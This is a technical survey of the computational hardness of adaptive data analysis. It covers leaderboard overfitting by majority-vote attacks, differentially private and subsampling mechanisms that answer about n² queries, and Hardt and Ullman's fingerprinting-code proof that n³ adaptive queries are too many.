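# The computational hardness of estimating the risk of many adaptively chosen classifiers on one sample

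## Testing many classifiers on one sample

Adaptive data analysis studies what goes wrong, and which remedies work, when an analyst asks many questions of the same data and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. A common case is testing classifiers, which are rules that assign a label to each record, such as "spam" or "not spam". The tester runs the classifier on a sample that was not used to build it, and takes the share of errors as an estimate of its error rate on new data. One sample can give accurate estimates for an enormous number of classifiers if all of them are fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, a team often submits a model to a benchmark, reads the score, changes the model and submits again, so from the second submission on, the model depends on the data used to score it.

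Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, put the problem in its present form and gave the first general methods for handling it. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method stays accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptively chosen questions about n data points. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered n³ to n², which is roughly the number of questions that efficient methods can answer accurately. Both theorems are worst-case results, showing that for any efficient method, some data source and some sequence of questions make its answers inaccurate. They do not show that the leaderboard of an ordinary competition is wrong.

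### Risk as a statistical query

Each record x is a string of d bits with a label y that is either 0 or 1. The sample S consists of n independent draws from an unknown distribution D over labelled records. A classifier f maps each x to 0 or 1. Its 0-1 loss on a labelled record is 1 if f(x) differs from y, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging this loss over the sample gives the empirical risk R_S(f), the number of errors divided by n. Averaging it over the whole distribution gives the risk R(f), the probability that f errs on a fresh draw. The tester can compute R_S(f) but wants to know R(f). Accuracy is one minus risk.

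A statistical query is a function q that gives every record a value between 0 and 1. Its correct answer, written q(D), is the average of q over the distribution D. (Some authors allow only the values 0 and 1.) The risk R(f) is the answer to the query that sets q(x, y) to 1 when f(x) ≠ y and to 0 otherwise. Dwork and colleagues list the error of a predictive model among the quantities that fit this form, along with means, moments and correlations.

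Risks are a subset of statistical queries, so any method that answers statistical queries can also estimate risks. This reduction goes in the wrong direction for proving that risks are hard to estimate. Hardt, Steinke and Ullman proved that statistical queries are hard to answer, but risks could conceivably be the easy ones.

Estimating the risks of adaptively chosen classifiers is no easier than answering adaptively chosen yes/no queries. Given any distribution D on unlabelled records and any yes/no query q, we can label every record 0 and use q itself as the classifier. On a record (x, 0) this classifier errs exactly when q(x) = 1, so its risk is q(D), the probability that q(x) = 1 when x is drawn from D. Suppose some mechanism, meaning an algorithm that holds the sample and answers the queries, could use n records to estimate the risks of k adaptively chosen classifiers to within an error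 α, whatever the distribution. The same mechanism could then answer k adaptively chosen yes/no queries with the same n and α, using one extra bit per record for the label.

The hardness holds when the label is any known function g of the record, not only when every label is 0 and the classifier that always outputs 0 is perfect. If f agrees with g wherever q is 0 and disagrees with g wherever q is 1, the loss of f on x is again q(x). The construction does not produce ordinary-looking classifiers, though, because its classifiers are as strange as the queries they encode, and the queries in the hardness proofs are very strange.

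### Classifiers fixed in advance

Suppose the analyst commits to k classifiers before seeing anything that depends on the sample. For one fixed classifier the n losses are independent draws with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives

Pr[ |R_S(f) − R(f)| > α ] ≤ 2·exp(−2α²n).

The chance that at least one of k classifiers strays is at most the sum of the k separate chances (the union bound), hence at most 2k·exp(−2α²n). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability β and solving for α gives

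α = √( ln(2k/β) / 2n ),

which is of the order √(log k / n). The logarithm is what makes test sets so economical. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, a single classifier comes with a margin of 1.4 percentage points. A thousand classifiers need 2.3 points and a million need 3.0. Anyone content with a margin of 5 points could score about 10²⁰ classifiers on those same 10,000 records.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least about √(log k / n) on a sample of size n, even when the k classifiers are fixed in advance.

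Hoeffding's inequality requires f to be independent of S. If f was chosen using scores on S, the n losses can no longer be treated as independent trials of a fixed rule, so the first step of the derivation fails. This can matter a great deal after only one look at the scores.

### The majority-vote attack

The procedure below uses no training data and knows nothing about the problem.

1. The analyst generates k random classifiers. For each of them, a fair coin decides the label of every possible record.
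2. The analyst submits all k and reads their accuracies on the sample.
3. Whenever a classifier scores below one half, the analyst flips it, swapping its 0s and 1s.
4. The final classifier gives each record the label that most of the k classifiers, after flipping, give it.

Each random classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on any distribution that doesn't put much of its weight on a small group of records. On a sample of n = 10,000 points, the number of correct labels has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the sample accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Its average distance from 50% is 1/√(2πn), or about 0.4 points. After the analyst flips the classifiers that scored below 50%, all k classifiers score at least 50% on the sample, and their average is about 50.4%.

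The vote adds these edges up. Fix one point of the sample. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that, given the scores, each random classifier is right on that point with probability equal to its score, independently of the other classifiers. The k votes on the point therefore behave like k tosses of a coin that favours the correct label by 1/√(2πn). The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), while the standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives √(2k/πn) standard deviations, so the majority is right on a sample point with probability of about

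Φ( √(2k/πn) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 the argument of Φ is 0.25 and the accuracy on the sample is 60%. For k = 10,000 it is 0.80, and the accuracy is 79%. On a record outside the sample the scores carry no information, the votes are plain coin tosses, and the final classifier is right half the time.

| Random classifiers submitted (n = 10,000) | Margin if all classifiers were fixed in advance | Sample accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
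|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 79% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 2.7 points | 94% | 50% |

The k random classifiers do not depend on the sample, so the margins in the second column hold for them. Only the last classifier submitted depends on the sample, and its estimate is off by 10, 29 or 44 points. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) counts a batch of queries fixed in advance as one round of adaptivity, so the attack needs two rounds.

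Blum and Hardt describe a version that discards the classifiers that score worse than one half instead of flipping them. This halves the number of votes, so by the same arithmetic 1,000 and 10,000 queries yield about 57% and 71%. They proved that the gain is of order √(k/n) even if every score is off by as much as 1/√n, so mild rounding does not prevent the attack. Kaggle, the competition platform whose scoring they modelled, rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to matter for any test set of realistic size. In their simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The attack drove the leaderboard error well below one half, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. They call it the boosting attack, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls it the majority attack.

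An analyst can get a result like this without cheating, through the ordinary practice of keeping what looked good on the sample and averaging it. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the analyst fits a linear model to pure noise with k attributes. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average on the sample is positive or negative, then combines all the attributes with the corresponding signs. The resulting model has an expected score of √(2k/πn) on the sample, the same expression as above, and a true score of zero.

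If the mechanism simply reports the empirical risk, a cleverer analyst cannot make the error much worse than √(k/n), according to an argument in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). If the analyst's choices follow a fixed rule, the first classifier is fixed. Its score can take only n + 1 values (0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1), so there are at most n + 1 candidates for the second classifier, at most (n + 1)² for the third, and so on. The tree of all classifiers the analyst might submit has roughly (n + 1)ᵏ members and does not depend on the sample. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the whole tree therefore limits the error to about √(k·log n / n).

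The tree argument gives a weak guarantee, covering only about 22 queries for n = 10,000 and a margin of 10 points. Using fresh data for every test does slightly better, since splitting the 10,000 records into 28 blocks of about 357 gives the same margin for 28 classifiers. The majority-vote attack needs 1,000 queries to produce an error of 10 points, so for a wide range of query counts in between, plain reuse of the sample is neither proven accurate to 10 points nor broken by this attack. As n grows, the guarantee and the attack together place the failure of empirical risks at k comparable to n, up to a logarithmic factor. Mechanisms that add random noise to their answers raise this limit to about n² queries.

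### The accuracy game

Asking whether any mechanism can do even better requires a definition that covers all possible mechanisms and analysts. Hardt and Ullman state this definition as a game.

1. The analyst chooses a distribution D over records of d bits.
2. The mechanism receives n independent draws from D. The analyst does not see them.
3. For k rounds, the analyst submits a query, which may depend on all earlier queries and answers, and the mechanism returns a number.

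The mechanism is accurate if, against every analyst, all k answers are within α of the true values q(D) with high probability. Accuracy is measured against the distribution because a mechanism could trivially match the sample by reporting sample averages. Hardt and Ullman keep α at a small constant, so their theorem does not depend on requiring greater precision as n grows. If the analyst had to fix all k queries before the game began, the queries would be independent of the sample, which is how *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) defines the non-adaptive setting. The Hoeffding calculation above would then bound the error of the sample averages.

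The game treats the analyst as an opponent. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a worst-case guarantee requires assuming an adversarial analyst. A mechanism that stays accurate when the analyst is trying to break it will also stay accurate when the analyst is merely careless.

Letting this opponent pick the distribution is more debatable. It is harmless for positive results because, as Huh (2026) remarks in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, the choice only strengthens the analyst, so a mechanism that wins the game also works in the natural situation where neither party knows D. It is a problem for negative results because the analyst in Steinke and Ullman's proof knows D, could work out every true answer unaided, and so would have no reason to query a sample. A limit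 proved with such an analyst might not hold for analysts who don't know D, an objection that researchers took up from 2016 on. The majority-vote attack avoids this objection because its analyst knows nothing about D, but it only defeats mechanisms whose answers stay very close to the sample averages.

Here, a mechanism is efficient if it answers each query q in time polynomial in n, d and |q|, the size of a circuit that computes q. The bound includes |q| because the mechanism usually has to evaluate q on its sample points. Polynomial time rules out enumerating all 2ᵈ possible records, which number about 10³⁰ at d = 100. The requirement restricts the mechanism only when records are long enough. If n is much larger than 2ᵈ, the sample closely matches D, and the empirical average is accurate for every query, adaptive or not. Hardt and Ullman's theorem therefore concerns data in which d grows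 faster than log n. This condition is mild, since twenty yes/no attributes already allow about a million different records.

### One-way functions, encryption and differential privacy

The n² limit for efficient mechanisms rests on the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm finds an input that f maps to the same value, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product efficiently. Results of this kind have to assume that one-way functions exist because nobody has proved it, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP.

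The hardness theorems assume one-way functions, and their proofs use private-key encryption, which exists exactly when one-way functions do. An encryption scheme has three efficient algorithms. The first generates a random secret key. The second uses the key to encrypt a message, which can be a single bit, with fresh randomness so that two encryptions of the same bit look different. The third uses the key to decrypt the ciphertext. The scheme is secure if an efficient adversary without the key cannot tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, even after seeing encryptions of any messages it chooses under that key. In the hardness proofs, each record contains its own key, and the analyst encrypts the query's value at each record with that record's key. The mechanism can therefore decrypt the query's values only at its sample points. An efficient mechanism that stayed accurate far beyond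 n² queries would have to extract information from the other ciphertexts, which would break the encryption.

Differential privacy comes from a different line of work, on publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if changing a single record in the data set can increase the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε plus an additive δ, where ε and δ are small numbers fixed beforehand. Anything computed from the output alone has the same property. So if every answer an analyst has seen came from a differentially private mechanism, no single record had much influence on the analyst's next query. Dwork and colleagues proved that the sample average of a query chosen in this way is, with high probability, close to its average over the distribution.

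## 2014 to 2016: Methods that answer about n² adaptive queries

The simplest mechanism based on differential privacy answers each query with its sample average plus random noise. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) gives as an example a version that adds independent Gaussian noise to each answer, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about √k/n, where k is the total number of queries. Dwork and colleagues used Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, to the same effect. The mechanism is efficient because it evaluates each query only on the n sample points.

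In the majority-vote attack on 10,000 records, exact scores for a million random classifiers are enough to build a final classifier that is right on essentially every sample point. But those scores differ by only about half a percentage point, while the noise at k = 10⁶ has a standard deviation of 10 points. An analyst who sees noisy scores therefore flips nearly as many classifiers the wrong way as the right way. By the earlier calculation, the vote's sample accuracy is then about Φ(1/√(2π)), or 65%, for every k much larger than n, because the noise grows as √k and cancels the gain from extra votes. Doubling the noise lowers this to 58%.

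That calculation covers a single attack. The guarantee holds against every possible analyst because the whole exchange between mechanism and analyst is differentially private.

### Why the whole exchange is private

Changing one of the n records moves a sample average by at most 1/n. If the noise has standard deviation σ, this shift changes the logarithm of the probability of a typical answer by about 1/(nσ). Over k answers, these changes partly cancel because some are positive and some negative, so their total is typically about √k/(nσ) rather than k/(nσ). Up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/δ, this total is the ε for all k answers together.

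The δ in the definition of differential privacy allows the guarantee to fail in the rare runs where the changes do not cancel. With δ = 0, the guarantee must hold in those runs too. Dwork and colleagues needed about k/α² records in that case, which is no better than using a fresh block of data for every query.

Older notions of stability limit how far an algorithm's output moves when one record changes. They are too weak here, because an output can move very little and still reveal the sample, as the exact sample average can. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* points out in a footnote that two queries can make the sample average fail if the answers have unlimited precision. The first query gives every possible record its own value between 0 and 1, chosen so that no two samples have the same average. The analyst works out the sample from the answer and then asks a query that equals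 1 on exactly the records in it. This second query has a sample average of 1, but its true value is close to 0 if the distribution is spread over many records.

Differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every possible output, so it also limits what an analyst can work out from the answers. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that private steps combine into a private procedure even when each step depends on the last, so a designer can check the mechanism one answer at a time without knowing how the analyst chooses queries.

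### From privacy to accuracy

Suppose the exchange is differentially private with parameters ε and δ, and the analyst arrives at a query q with average q(S) on the sample and true value q(D). *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) begins with a short argument that swaps one record for another.

1. Draw the sample S from D, along with one spare record x′ that the mechanism never receives.
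2. Pick a sample record xᵢ and imagine a second run of the exchange with x′ in its place. By privacy, the probability of any outcome differs between the two runs by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ.
3. In the second run xᵢ had no influence on q, so it acts as a fresh draw from D, and the expected value of q(xᵢ) equals the expected value of q(D).
4. In the real run, then, the expected value of q(xᵢ) is within e^ε − 1 + δ of the expected value of q(D). Averaging over all n records gives

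|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

For small ε, the right-hand side is about ε + δ, so choosing ε comparable to α keeps the expected gap comparable to α.

This inequality concerns expected values, which can hide a small chance of a large error, whereas accuracy requires all k answers to be right at once with high probability. To prove this stronger guarantee, Bassily and colleagues use an algorithm they call a monitor, which exists only in the proof and so can use D. It runs about 1/β independent copies of the exchange, each on its own sample, and picks the query with the worst error in any copy. If each copy had a chance β of giving a bad answer, the monitor would find one with constant probability. But each record affects only one copy, so the monitor is as private as a single exchange, and a version of the swapping argument for several samples shows that no private algorithm can do this.

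*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that needs no monitor. After the exchange ends, the proof replaces the sample with a new one drawn from the posterior, which is the distribution of samples given the transcript of queries and answers. The new sample and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the old sample and the transcript, so the answers are as likely to be accurate on the new sample as on the old one. Because the answers were fixed before the new draw, they can be this reliable only if each is close to the query's average over the posterior.

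That step doesn't use privacy. Privacy is needed to show that the posterior average is close to q(D). No single record had much influence on the transcript, so by Bayes' rule the transcript reveals little about any single record, and the posterior average of q differs from q(D) by about e^ε − 1. Suppose the answers are within α′ of the sample averages except with probability β′. Then for any positive c and c′, every answer is within

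α′ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2c′

of the truth, except with probability β′/c + δ/c′. The terms in c and c′ are cheap, since the noise needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/β′ and of 1/δ.

### Where the errors balance

The mechanism makes two kinds of error. The noise moves each answer about σ away from the sample average, and overfitting moves the sample average about ε = √k/(nσ) away from the true value. More noise increases the first error and reduces the second. The two are equal when σ = k^¼/√n. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* gives this value, up to constants, as the error of the Gaussian mechanism, compared with √(k/n) for sample averages without noise. Setting the error equal to α and solving for k gives k ≈ α⁴n², so at any constant α the mechanism answers about n² queries.

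The table works this out for n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Queries k | Noise √k/n | Error with the best choice of noise, k^¼/√n | Error of plain sample averages, √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 0.32 | no guarantee |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 1 | no guarantee |

At k = 10⁶, noise with standard deviation √k/n shifts a typical answer by several percentage points, and the largest of the million noise draws is close to 50 points. At k = n² = 10⁸, the standard deviation equals the entire range of a risk. Always answering one half, without using the data, would do better because the error would never exceed 0.5.

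Dwork and colleagues' original analysis needed a sample of about √k/α^2.5 records, and Bassily and colleagues lowered this to √k/α². For α = 0.1, the same sample can therefore answer about ten times as many queries, ignoring constants. The improvement comes mainly from allowing a larger δ. With a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires a δ of about 10⁻⁸⁸, while Bassily and colleagues' theorem requires about 10⁻⁴. The newer theorem also covers any statistic that changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, such as the error of the best decision tree of a given size.

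The constants in these theorems were so large that, as Jung and colleagues remark, the literature had little effect on practice. Their own proof improves the constants. Their formula for the Gaussian mechanism, with a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, gives the following comparison with splitting the data into fresh blocks:

- With 10,000 records, the formula covers 2 queries and splitting covers 28.
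- With about 150,000 records, each covers a little over 300.
- With a million records, the formula covers more than 11,000 and splitting about 1,800.

The n² therefore describes how the guarantee grows with the sample size n. On a test set of ordinary size, anyone can certify far fewer than n² queries.

### Noise from subsampling alone

Blanc (2023) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that the mechanism does not need to add noise to the sample average. For each query q, the mechanism draws m records at random from the sample, with replacement. For each drawn record x, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability q(x), then returns the share of heads. When q is the loss of a classifier, q(x) is 0 or 1, so the coin is unnecessary and the answer is the error rate on a random subsample.

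With m of order log k/α², this mechanism answers k adaptive queries from about √k/α² records, up to logarithmic factors. It reads about n/√k records per query, which is about 10 when there are 10,000 records and a million queries. At k = n² it reads a single record per query, so each risk estimate is 0 or 1.

The error bound also shrinks when the true risk p is close to 0 or 1. The error is at most α·√(p(1 − p)) or α², whichever is larger. If α is below 0.1, the bound for a classifier with a risk of 1% is about five times smaller than for one with a risk of 50%. This helps when comparing good classifiers, whose risks are all small.

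Ordinary differential privacy can't explain why this works. Suppose q equals 1 on exactly one record of the sample, and the mechanism answers with the value of q at one random record. The answer is 1 with probability 1/n. Replacing the record where q is 1 with one where q is 0 lowers that probability to 0, so δ must be at least 1/n whatever ε is. Over k answers the δs add up to about k/n, so the argument works only up to about n queries.

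Blanc avoids this by averaging over which record changes instead of taking the worst case. In the example only one record in n is sensitive, so a change matters far less on average. The proof bounds the mutual information between the answers and the sample, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the mechanism gives V one-bit answers, this information is at most 4V/n, and the resulting overfitting is of order √V/n. Answering k queries with about 1/α² bits each makes V about k/α². Keeping √V/n below α then requires n to be at least about √k/α², the same as for Gaussian noise. Blanc reports that Dagan and Kur obtained a slightly better dependence on k in 2022, using noise from a specially constructed bounded distribution. All of these methods reach their limit at about n² queries.

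### Private multiplicative weights

A mechanism can answer far more queries if its running time is not limited. Dwork and colleagues obtained such a mechanism by applying their theorem to private multiplicative weights, an algorithm that Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum had published in 2010 for privately answering queries about a fixed data set. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the data, a distribution D̂ that gives a weight to each of the 2ᵈ possible records, with all weights equal at the start. For each query q, it takes these steps.

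1. It computes q(D̂), the answer according to its current estimate.
2. It compares q(D̂) with the sample average q(S), using a noisy test.
3. If the two are close, it returns q(D̂) and changes nothing.
4. If they are far apart, it returns q(S) plus noise and corrects the estimate. When q(D̂) was too low, it raises the weight of each record x by a factor that grows with q(x), and when q(D̂) was too high it lowers the weight in the same way. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

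Only the corrections use up much privacy. The noisy test can report "close" with almost no privacy loss, and Dwork and colleagues later used the same technique in the reusable holdout. *Iterative Constructions and Private Data Release* (2011) shows that, for error α, the number of corrections is at most 4·ln(2ᵈ)/α², or about 2.8·d/α², regardless of k. This holds because each correction brings D̂ closer to the sample by at least a fixed amount, measured by relative entropy, and the initial distance is at most ln(2ᵈ). For 100-bit records and an error of 0.1, the algorithm makes at most about 28,000 corrections, whether the analyst asks a hundred thousand queries or 10³⁰.

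In Bassily and colleagues' analysis, answering k queries takes a sample of about √d·log k/α³ records. For constant α, Hardt and Ullman express this as about 2^(n/√d) queries, up to logarithms in the exponent. The exponent shrinks quickly as α decreases. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, it is only about 1 for 10,000 records but about 100 for a million. The √d comes from keeping an estimate for every possible kind of record, and later work proved that some such dependence on d is unavoidable.

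The obstacle is running time. Each query requires a sum over all 2ᵈ weights, and according to Huh, the time for an update is also proportional to 2ᵈ. For d = 20 there are a million weights, which a computer can handle easily. For d = 40 there are a trillion, which take up about nine terabytes of memory. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and 2⁷⁸⁴ is about 10²³⁶.

Dwork and colleagues also found an efficient mechanism that answers exponentially many queries if the analyst asks them in a few rounds and chooses all the queries in a round before seeing any of that round's answers. It needs about r·log k/α² records to answer k queries in r rounds. The majority-vote attack takes only two rounds, so this mechanism easily withstands it. An analyst who adapts after every answer uses k rounds, which removes the advantage.

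By 2014, an efficient mechanism could answer about n² fully adaptive queries, and an inefficient one could answer exponentially many. It was not known whether an efficient mechanism could also answer exponentially many. Jonathan Ullman had proved in 2013, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient differentially private mechanism can answer much more than n² queries. But a mechanism can be accurate on the distribution without being private, so, as Hardt and Ullman point out, an efficient mechanism that was not differentially private might still have answered exponentially many adaptive queries.

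## 2014: Hardt and Ullman's proof that n³ queries are too many

Assuming one-way functions exist, Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient mechanism with n samples can answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptively chosen queries with every answer within 1/2000 of the true value. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows and absorbs logarithmic factors. The proof describes a distribution and an efficient analyst that together make every efficient mechanism fail. The analyst identifies the records in the mechanism's sample one at a time, then asks a query that the mechanism cannot answer accurately from the few records still unidentified.

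The margin of 1/2000 is constant but very small. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees it for a single classifier with 95% confidence only when the sample has more than seven million records. Only the last query of the attack needs this precision. The earlier queries work against any mechanism whose answers are accurate to within 1/12, or about 8 percentage points.

The theorem also requires the record length d to grow faster than log n, because otherwise private multiplicative weights would run in polynomial time and answer exponentially many queries. If the proof assumes only ordinary one-way functions, d must be at least some fixed power of n, which can be as small as n^0.01. To let d be close to log n, Hardt and Ullman make the stronger but standard assumption that there are one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

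### Fingerprinting codes

The tool for identifying records is the fingerprinting code, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced for copy protection. A company that sells a film, say, to many customers hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy so that it can trace illegal copies. Customers who compare their copies can find the positions where their codewords differ and put either bit there in a pirated copy. They cannot find the positions where all their codewords agree, so the pirated copy keeps the shared bit there. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, call this the marking assumption. A fingerprinting code comes with a tracing algorithm that, given the pirated codeword, with high probability identifies someone in the group that made it.

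Ullman (2012), in *Answering n^{2+o(1)} Counting Queries with Differential Privacy is Hard*, explains tracing with Boneh and Shaw's own code, which is simple but long. Each customer, numbered from 1 to n, has a codeword that forms one row of a table. A column of type i gives a 1 to customers 1 to i and a 0 to everyone else. The table contains many columns of each type from 0 to n, in random order.

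In columns of type 0 every customer has a 0, so the pirated copy has a 0 there, and in columns of type n it has a 1. The share of 1s in the pirated copy therefore rises from 0 to 1 between type 0 and type n, so it must jump by at least 1/n between some type i − 1 and type i. Those two types differ only in customer i's bit, so a group without customer i cannot tell them apart and could produce such a jump only by chance. The tracing algorithm therefore names customer i. Distinguishing a jump of 1/n from chance takes about n² columns of each type, or n³ in total.

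Gábor Tardos found a code with about n² columns, which is close to the shortest possible. For each column, he draws a probability p from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, and gives each customer a 1 with probability p, independently. The tracing algorithm scores the customers on the columns where the pirated copy has a 1. In each of these columns, a customer with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a customer with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).

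For a customer outside the group, the points in each column have mean zero and variance at most 1, so the total score over ℓ columns is typically at most √ℓ. The group cannot keep its scores that low, because under the marking assumption it must output a 1 wherever all its members have a 1 and cannot output a 1 wherever they all have a 0. With the constants that Bun and colleagues use, the scores of a group of n add up to at least ℓ/10. Some member must then score at least ℓ/(10n), which exceeds √ℓ once ℓ is larger than 100n². Increasing ℓ by a further logarithmic factor makes errors rare.

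### Recovering the sample from a natural mechanism

Hardt and Ullman first prove the theorem for natural mechanisms, a case that needs no cryptography. A mechanism is natural if it gives the same answer, or the same distribution of answers if it is random, to any two queries that agree on every sample point. Reporting sample averages, adding Gaussian noise to them, and subsampling are all natural. Private multiplicative weights is not, because it evaluates each query on every possible record.

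The distribution is uniform over points numbered 1 to 2000n, and the mechanism receives n draws, nearly all of them different. The attack treats each point as a customer and the mechanism's sample as the group of pirates. Each column of a fingerprinting code becomes a query whose value at point i is customer i's bit. If every sample point has a 1 in a given column, an answer close to the sample average rounds to 1. The rounded answers therefore obey the marking assumption, and the tracing algorithm identifies a point in the sample.

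A fingerprinting code is only guaranteed to identify one member of a group, because the group can always copy one member's codeword and leave no trace of the others. The analyst therefore starts again for each sample point it wants to identify.

1. The analyst generates a new fingerprinting code for 2000n customers, with about n² columns.
2. The analyst submits every column as a query, after setting its value to 0 at all the points already traced.
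3. The analyst runs the tracing algorithm on the answers and adds the point it names to the list of traced points.
4. The analyst repeats these steps until n − 500 rounds are complete.

Step 2 ensures that each round finds a new point. A natural mechanism's answers depend only on the values of each query at the mechanism's sample points, and those values are 0 at the traced points. The answers therefore contain no information about the traced points' codewords, so the tracing algorithm must identify an untraced point. The attack takes about n rounds of about n² queries each, or about n³ queries in total.

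Queries within a round do not depend on one another's answers. The attack is adaptive only because each round leaves out the points found earlier, so it takes about n rounds of adaptivity, while the majority vote takes two. The attack is consistent with Dwork and colleagues' efficient mechanism for a few rounds, because that mechanism needs more than n records once the number of rounds reaches n.

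### The final query

After the last round, at most 500 sample points remain untraced. The analyst tosses a coin. On heads, the final query is 0 everywhere. On tails, the analyst picks a random 1/500 of all the points and sets the query to 1 on the untraced ones and 0 everywhere else. The true answer is 0 on heads, and on tails it lies between 0.0015 and 0.002, because fewer than n of the 2000n points have been traced.

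On tails, the chance that the random set misses all 500 untraced sample points is about (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 37%. When it does, the query is 0 on the entire sample, as on heads, so a natural mechanism must answer the same way in both cases. No number is within 0.0005 of both 0 and 0.0015. The mechanism's best answer is 0, which is still wrong when the coin shows tails and the set misses the untraced sample points, about 18% of the time. An accurate mechanism may fail only with a probability that tends to zero, so no natural mechanism is accurate on this many queries, however long it runs.

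### Hiding the queries with encryption

In general a mechanism receives each query as a circuit and can evaluate it on any record, including records outside its sample. This defeats the attack above, because a mechanism that evaluated every query on all 2000n points and reported the average would be exactly right. Although a mechanism does not receive the distribution, private multiplicative weights would be efficient and accurate here for large n, because the records are so short. For n = 10,000, the 20 million points fit into 25-bit records.

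To block this, Hardt and Ullman attach a secret key to each point. The analyst draws 2000n random keys, and the distribution is uniform over the records (i, skᵢ), where skᵢ is the key of point i.

1. For each point i, the analyst encrypts the bit that the fingerprinting code gives to i in this column, using the key skᵢ.
2. The query's circuit contains all 2000n ciphertexts.
3. Given a record (i, s), the circuit decrypts the i-th ciphertext with s and outputs the result, or outputs 0 if the analyst has already traced point i.

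The mechanism has the keys of its sample points and no others. The analyst encrypts the final query in the same way.

The key's length also explains the condition on d, because the record has to hold both the key and the point's number. If the key had only a few times log n bits, the number of possible keys would be a fixed power of n, and an efficient mechanism could try them all.

To prove that the encryption works, Hardt and Ullman compare the real attack with an ideal one, in which every ciphertext for a point outside the sample encrypts a 0. In the ideal attack, the mechanism receives no information about the code's bits at those points, so the argument for natural mechanisms applies, and the analyst recovers all but 500 of the sample points.

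An efficient mechanism behaves the same way in both attacks, up to a negligible difference in probability, because otherwise an adversary could break the encryption by simulating the game. The adversary would generate the keys for the sample points and request all the other ciphertexts from an outside source, which encrypts either the correct bits or only 0s. It would then run the mechanism on these queries and check whether the analyst recovers the sample. Since the mechanism behaves differently in the two cases, the result would give the adversary information about which bits the source encrypted, and a secure encryption scheme does not allow an efficient adversary to learn this.

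The simulation runs the mechanism, so it counts as a break of the encryption only if the mechanism is efficient. This is the only step in the proof that uses efficiency. The proof doesn't need this argument for natural mechanisms, because by definition their answers don't depend on the query's values outside the sample.

When records are long enough, the lower bound holds for all mechanisms without a computational assumption. A one-time pad hides a bit by adding a random key bit to it modulo 2 and uses each key bit only once. Without the key, the ciphertext is a fair coin toss, so no amount of computing power can recover the bit. Each query encrypts one bit per point, so a key of about n³ bits lasts for the whole attack. Hardt and Ullman conclude that no mechanism, even with unlimited time, can answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptive queries when d is also about n^(3+o(1)). This does not contradict the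 guarantee of about 2^(n/√d) queries for private multiplicative weights, which is trivial at that record length.

Hardt and Ullman point to genetic studies as data with this shape, since these often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. With n = 100, n³ is a million. Only the dimensions are comparable, because the distribution in the proof consists of random keys and doesn't resemble genomes.

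### Accuracy on the sample and on the distribution

The tracing algorithm needs answers that fit the untraced sample points, whereas the theorem assumes answers that fit the distribution. A mechanism could in principle be right about the distribution while the few remaining sample points had quite different averages, and tracing would then fail. Three bounds connect the two kinds of accuracy:

- Each answer is within 1/12 of the query's true value, by assumption.
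- The true value is within 1/2000 of the column's average over all 2000n points, because the analyst has set at most n of the values to 0.
- In at least 99% of the columns, that average is within 1/6 of the average over the untraced sample points.

Added together, these bounds put the answers within 1/3 of the average over the untraced sample points, in all but 1% of the columns.

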